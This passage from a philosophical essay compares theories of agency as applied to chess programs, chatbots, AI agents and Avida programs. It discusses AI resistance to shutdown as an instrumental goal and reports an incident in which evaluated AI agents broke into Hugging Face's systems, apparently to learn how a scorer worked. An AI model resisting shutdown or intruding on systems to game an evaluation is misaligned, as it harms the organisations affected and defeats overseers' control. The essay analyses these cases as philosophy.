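The selected-history account does not require a system to maintain itself, so it may give a different answer. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that such systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can act for reasons. AlphaZero learned from reward and looks ahead. It scores positions as it does because scoring them that way led to wins, much as frogs snap at black spots because the spots were usually flies.

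On Dretske's account, such a program might even have a better claim than the bacterium to act for reasons, because it has learned. But its makers can copy the finished program onto a thousand computers, and the copies inherit what the original learned, just as bacteria inherit their responses.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière extend the argument to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that training on people's preferences can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. For example, if people prefer true answers, training may preserve a state because it tracks which cities are in which countries. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including theories that appeal to functions.

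Some kinds of training resemble selection more than others. When a model learns to predict text, the algorithm calculates which small changes to the weights would reduce the error, and makes them. If it raises a weight from 0.40 to 0.41, it does so because it calculated that the higher value would reduce the error, not because a network with that value had outperformed one with the lower value. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection because the system has to produce an output before it can be rewarded.

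Even if training gives a network functions, a system can be shaped by success without having anything to lose. A knife that no longer cuts fails at its purpose but is no worse off. When a chatbot gives a user a wrong answer, it may fail by a standard set by its training, but it continues to operate as before. A wrong answer during training leads to a correction that changes the network without threatening its existence.

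### Copying, deletion and replacement

Companies copy successful models and retire unsuccessful ones, which might give models the stakes that the fitness view requires. Suppose a company runs model A on 900 servers and model B on 100, finds that customers prefer B's answers, and reverses the numbers. B now has nine times as many copies as before because of how it responded. Under a literal reading of the fitness view's definition, B's responses were relevant to its reproduction.

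This argument may prove too much, since manufacturers do the same with thermostats. It is also unclear whether the thing at risk is a conversation, a running copy, the file of weights or a whole series of models. Deleting one running copy destroys very little if 899 others are identical. Even if the company deletes every running copy, it can start the model again from a saved file. A bacterium may also have identical sisters, but nobody can restore it after it bursts.

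Like AI systems, some animals rely on humans for reproduction. Farmers decide when dairy cows breed, but each cow keeps herself alive by eating, drinking and avoiding danger, whereas a model's weights stay on a disk whatever the model does. An AI agent that had to earn the rent for its own server would be more like the cow. If it served its customers badly, it would run out of money and stop, so it would need information about them to keep existing. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account, it would have some claim to agency. Barandiaran might still object that it did not produce itself, and Jaeger (2023), who also approaches agency through the self-production of living things, considers true agency in artificial systems extremely unlikely.

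Some participants at the symposium thought that apparent resistance to shutdown in advanced AI systems might be a sign of emerging agency. Others replied that behaviour alone does not show a genuine desire. A system might resist shutdown only because it could not finish its task once it was off. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, calls such an aim an instrumental goal, meaning an unprogrammed goal that helps a system reach a programmed one. Successful resistance would help the system survive, so it would be a fitness-relevant response. A system could therefore acquire a stake in its survival from a goal unrelated to survival.

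Avida programs meet the definition more directly. A program that performs a rewarded operation gets more processing time, copies itself sooner and takes over more of the available space. Laura Grabowski and colleagues (2010) also evolved Avida programs that followed a trail and could remember their last turn when a marker meant they should repeat it. Copying a program inside Avida produces a real copy, which is a reply to the objection that these programs have only simulated fitness.

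A better objection is that Avida programs do nothing to maintain themselves, since the computer preserves them until something overwrites them. Supporters of the fitness view who require only that a system's responses affect its reproduction must still accept that a program of a few dozen instructions can act, even if an AI agent that repairs software cannot. Supporters who require self-maintenance can deny that either one acts.

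### The thermostat in two frames

On Dennett's view, which might be called interpretive, whether a system counts as an agent depends on how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour, not on experience or stakes. Dennett recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of the program contained that thought, but ascribing it to the program helped predict how it would play.

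In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) notes that if a human produced a chatbot's replies, we would treat them as intentional actions, and asks whether we should treat them the same way when they come from the chatbot. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) finds it natural to speak loosely of what a chatbot knows or thinks, because this helps make sense of its replies. He also urges people to remember how differently it works from a human.

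Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to language models is useful. If a person thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, we can predict from that one belief that she will pay 60 cents, but not 80, for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Smolin and Wilder found that inferred beliefs similarly help predict what highly capable models will do, and that these predictions generally improve as models become more capable.

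Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define beliefs and desires so that researchers can look for them inside a system. Beliefs are the probabilities the system assigns to states of its surroundings, and desires are its preferences about what it will observe. They measure the system's agency partly by its "empowerment", which is how far its actions can affect its later observations. A system with four actions that reliably produce four different results has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, but it has none if all four produce the same result. Bergerot objected that empowerment measures control and leaves out goals. For example, a prisoner in a locked cell has little empowerment but may want as much as anyone else.

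All these tests require decisions about what to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that a system has agency only relative to a "reference frame", a set of four choices. Someone must choose where the system ends, which causes to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. Here is how the choices might go for a thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C:

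| Choice | A frame on which it is an agent | A frame on which it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sensor, switch and heater together | Only the metal strip that bends as it warms |
| Source of action | Causes inside the room | Causes that include the person who set the dial |
| Goal | Any result that its output can be said to aim at | Only a result that it could reach in several ways |
| Adaptation | Any change in output | Only a change in the rule it follows |

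The boundary matters because the thermostat and heater together can warm the room, while the metal strip only bends. The boundary could also go around the whole house, so that the indoor temperature is part of the system and the weather is its environment.

The choice of goal causes even more trouble. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that sets the temperature to 20°C whatever happens. One could still say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20°C, or that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. If every result is equally good under a goal, that goal fits any behaviour, because no action could be a mistake. Excluding such goals requires another rule, such as Dennett's advice to ascribe a goal only where it helps with prediction.

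In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this view makes agency a matter of the observer's perspective instead of a property of the system. They propose a condition based only on how a system processes information. The system's past activity must be able to change the rule it uses to turn input into output. A thermostat does not meet this condition because its rule is fixed.

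Their condition may have the same problem. A language model with fixed weights always applies the same rule if the whole conversation so far counts as its input. If only the latest message counts, the rule appears to change, because earlier messages affect how the model responds. Kagan and colleagues also seem to have described the same device in two ways, though in classes that fall short of their condition. They list on/off thermostats in their lowest class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the next one up, but "bang-bang" is usually another name for on/off control.

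A frame-dependent property can still be real. A woman walking forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both speeds are facts about her. Likewise, once someone has specified a boundary, a goal and the other choices, the thermostat either meets those conditions or doesn't.

The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet defined their frames mathematically. They also exaggerate when they call the choices arbitrary, since some choices let an observer predict far more than others. They take the condition of individuality from Barandiaran and colleagues but let the observer, rather than the system, determine the boundary. Abel and colleagues have shown that anyone who measures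 agency must make choices, but they have not ruled out that some choices fit nature better than others.

### Verdicts on the four systems

These conclusions follow from the definitions, though several depend on disputed facts. The recognition view predicts only whether people will see agency or mind in an artificial agent.

| | Recognition view | Consciousness view | Fitness view | Interpretive view |
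|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | People may see an agent, because it answers every move | Not an agent, because it presumably feels nothing | Not an agent, because losing does not endanger it | Agent within the game, because its aims predict its moves |
| Chatbot | People will often see an agent, because it replies fluently and promptly | Agent only if it has experiences, which is disputed | Not an agent, because a bad answer does not endanger it | Agent to some extent, because ascribing beliefs helps predict its replies |
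| AI agent with tools and memory | People will often see an agent, because it also gets things done | Agent only if it has experiences, which is disputed | Not an agent, unless its continued existence depends on what it does | Agent, because its goals predict how it gets round obstacles |
| Avida program | People will rarely see an agent, because it gives few familiar cues | Not an agent, because it presumably feels nothing | Agent if reproduction is enough, but not if it must maintain itself | Barely an agent, because its instructions usually predict it just as well |

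### The intrusion of July 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that during a security evaluation in July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

To prevent another intrusion, an engineer has to predict what such systems will do when they have a goal, powerful tools and a barrier in the way. People with different views of agency can make the same prediction and take the same precautions. It is also difficult to describe the event usefully without saying that the systems were *trying* to do something. Barandiaran and Almendros thought it too early to judge whether language models could operate even as if they were agents, but after July it is hard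 to doubt that they sometimes can.

The views agree on what the computers did during the intrusion but differ on whether the systems acted. On the consciousness view, if the systems had no experiences, only the people who built and ran them acted. On the self-maintenance account, the systems were not agents either, because their existence did not depend on their own activity. On the interpretive view, they were agents, and whether to count about 700 of them or one large group depends on which description better predicts what happened next.

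### Prediction, responsibility and moral consideration

Different views of agency may suit different purposes, and the interpretive view is the most useful for prediction. Chai and Railton describe agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and people who design or supervise AI systems need to know about that capacity. At the symposium, the AI researcher Tegan Maharaj listed goal-directedness, long-term planning, flexible behaviour and direct effects on the world as signs of agency. She said that consciousness was unnecessary for the kinds of agency that matter in many questions of safety.

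Being able to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent does not establish who is morally responsible for that behaviour. Keshet accepts that it may be useful to treat a model as if it had beliefs, but denies that this makes the model responsible, and assigns responsibility to the people and institutions that design, deploy and use it. If he is right that responsibility requires taking one's actions as one's own, the interpretive view is too permissive a test of responsibility. The consciousness view is a better test if only conscious beings can take their actions as their own. Formosa and colleagues think that a future system might have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness, so it remains open whether moral agency requires consciousness.

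The law can decide who or what is legally responsible. Fourie distinguishes legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting, from moral agency. Companies can sign contracts and appear in court whether or not they have minds. A newborn has legal rights but cannot make a contract, so having rights also differs from having legal agency. Fourie argues that separating legal from moral agency makes it possible to consider AI systems as legal agents without assuming they are moral agents. He observes that nobody, including the companies and their developers, has been held to be the agent responsible for the unauthorised actions in recent security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

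Making an AI system legally liable would not by itself compensate anyone, because the system owns nothing. A legislature would have to require the system's owners to provide money or insurance, and might find it simpler to make the owners liable directly. None of the philosophical views settles which arrangement is best.

Moral consideration concerns what we owe to a system, not what it can do. The consciousness view is the most relevant here because many philosophers think that a being must be able to feel before anyone can wrong it. Formosa and colleagues also hold that only conscious beings are owed moral consideration for their own sake. If so, we could owe nothing to an AI system that acts, but we would owe a great deal to a fully paralysed patient who can feel pain. Someone who thinks that getting what one wants is good in itself might extend moral consideration to a system with desires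 but no feelings. A defender of the fitness view could say that anything with something at stake has interests, but that would include bacteria, which few people feel obliged to protect.

The recognition view is more useful for anticipating how people will treat machines and one another. Hattiangadi worried at the symposium that people would trust systems that only seem to be agents. The philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel raised the opposite danger, that as it becomes harder to tell people from machines in conversation, someone may suspect that whoever is replying is not an agent, and so ignore or manipulate a real person.
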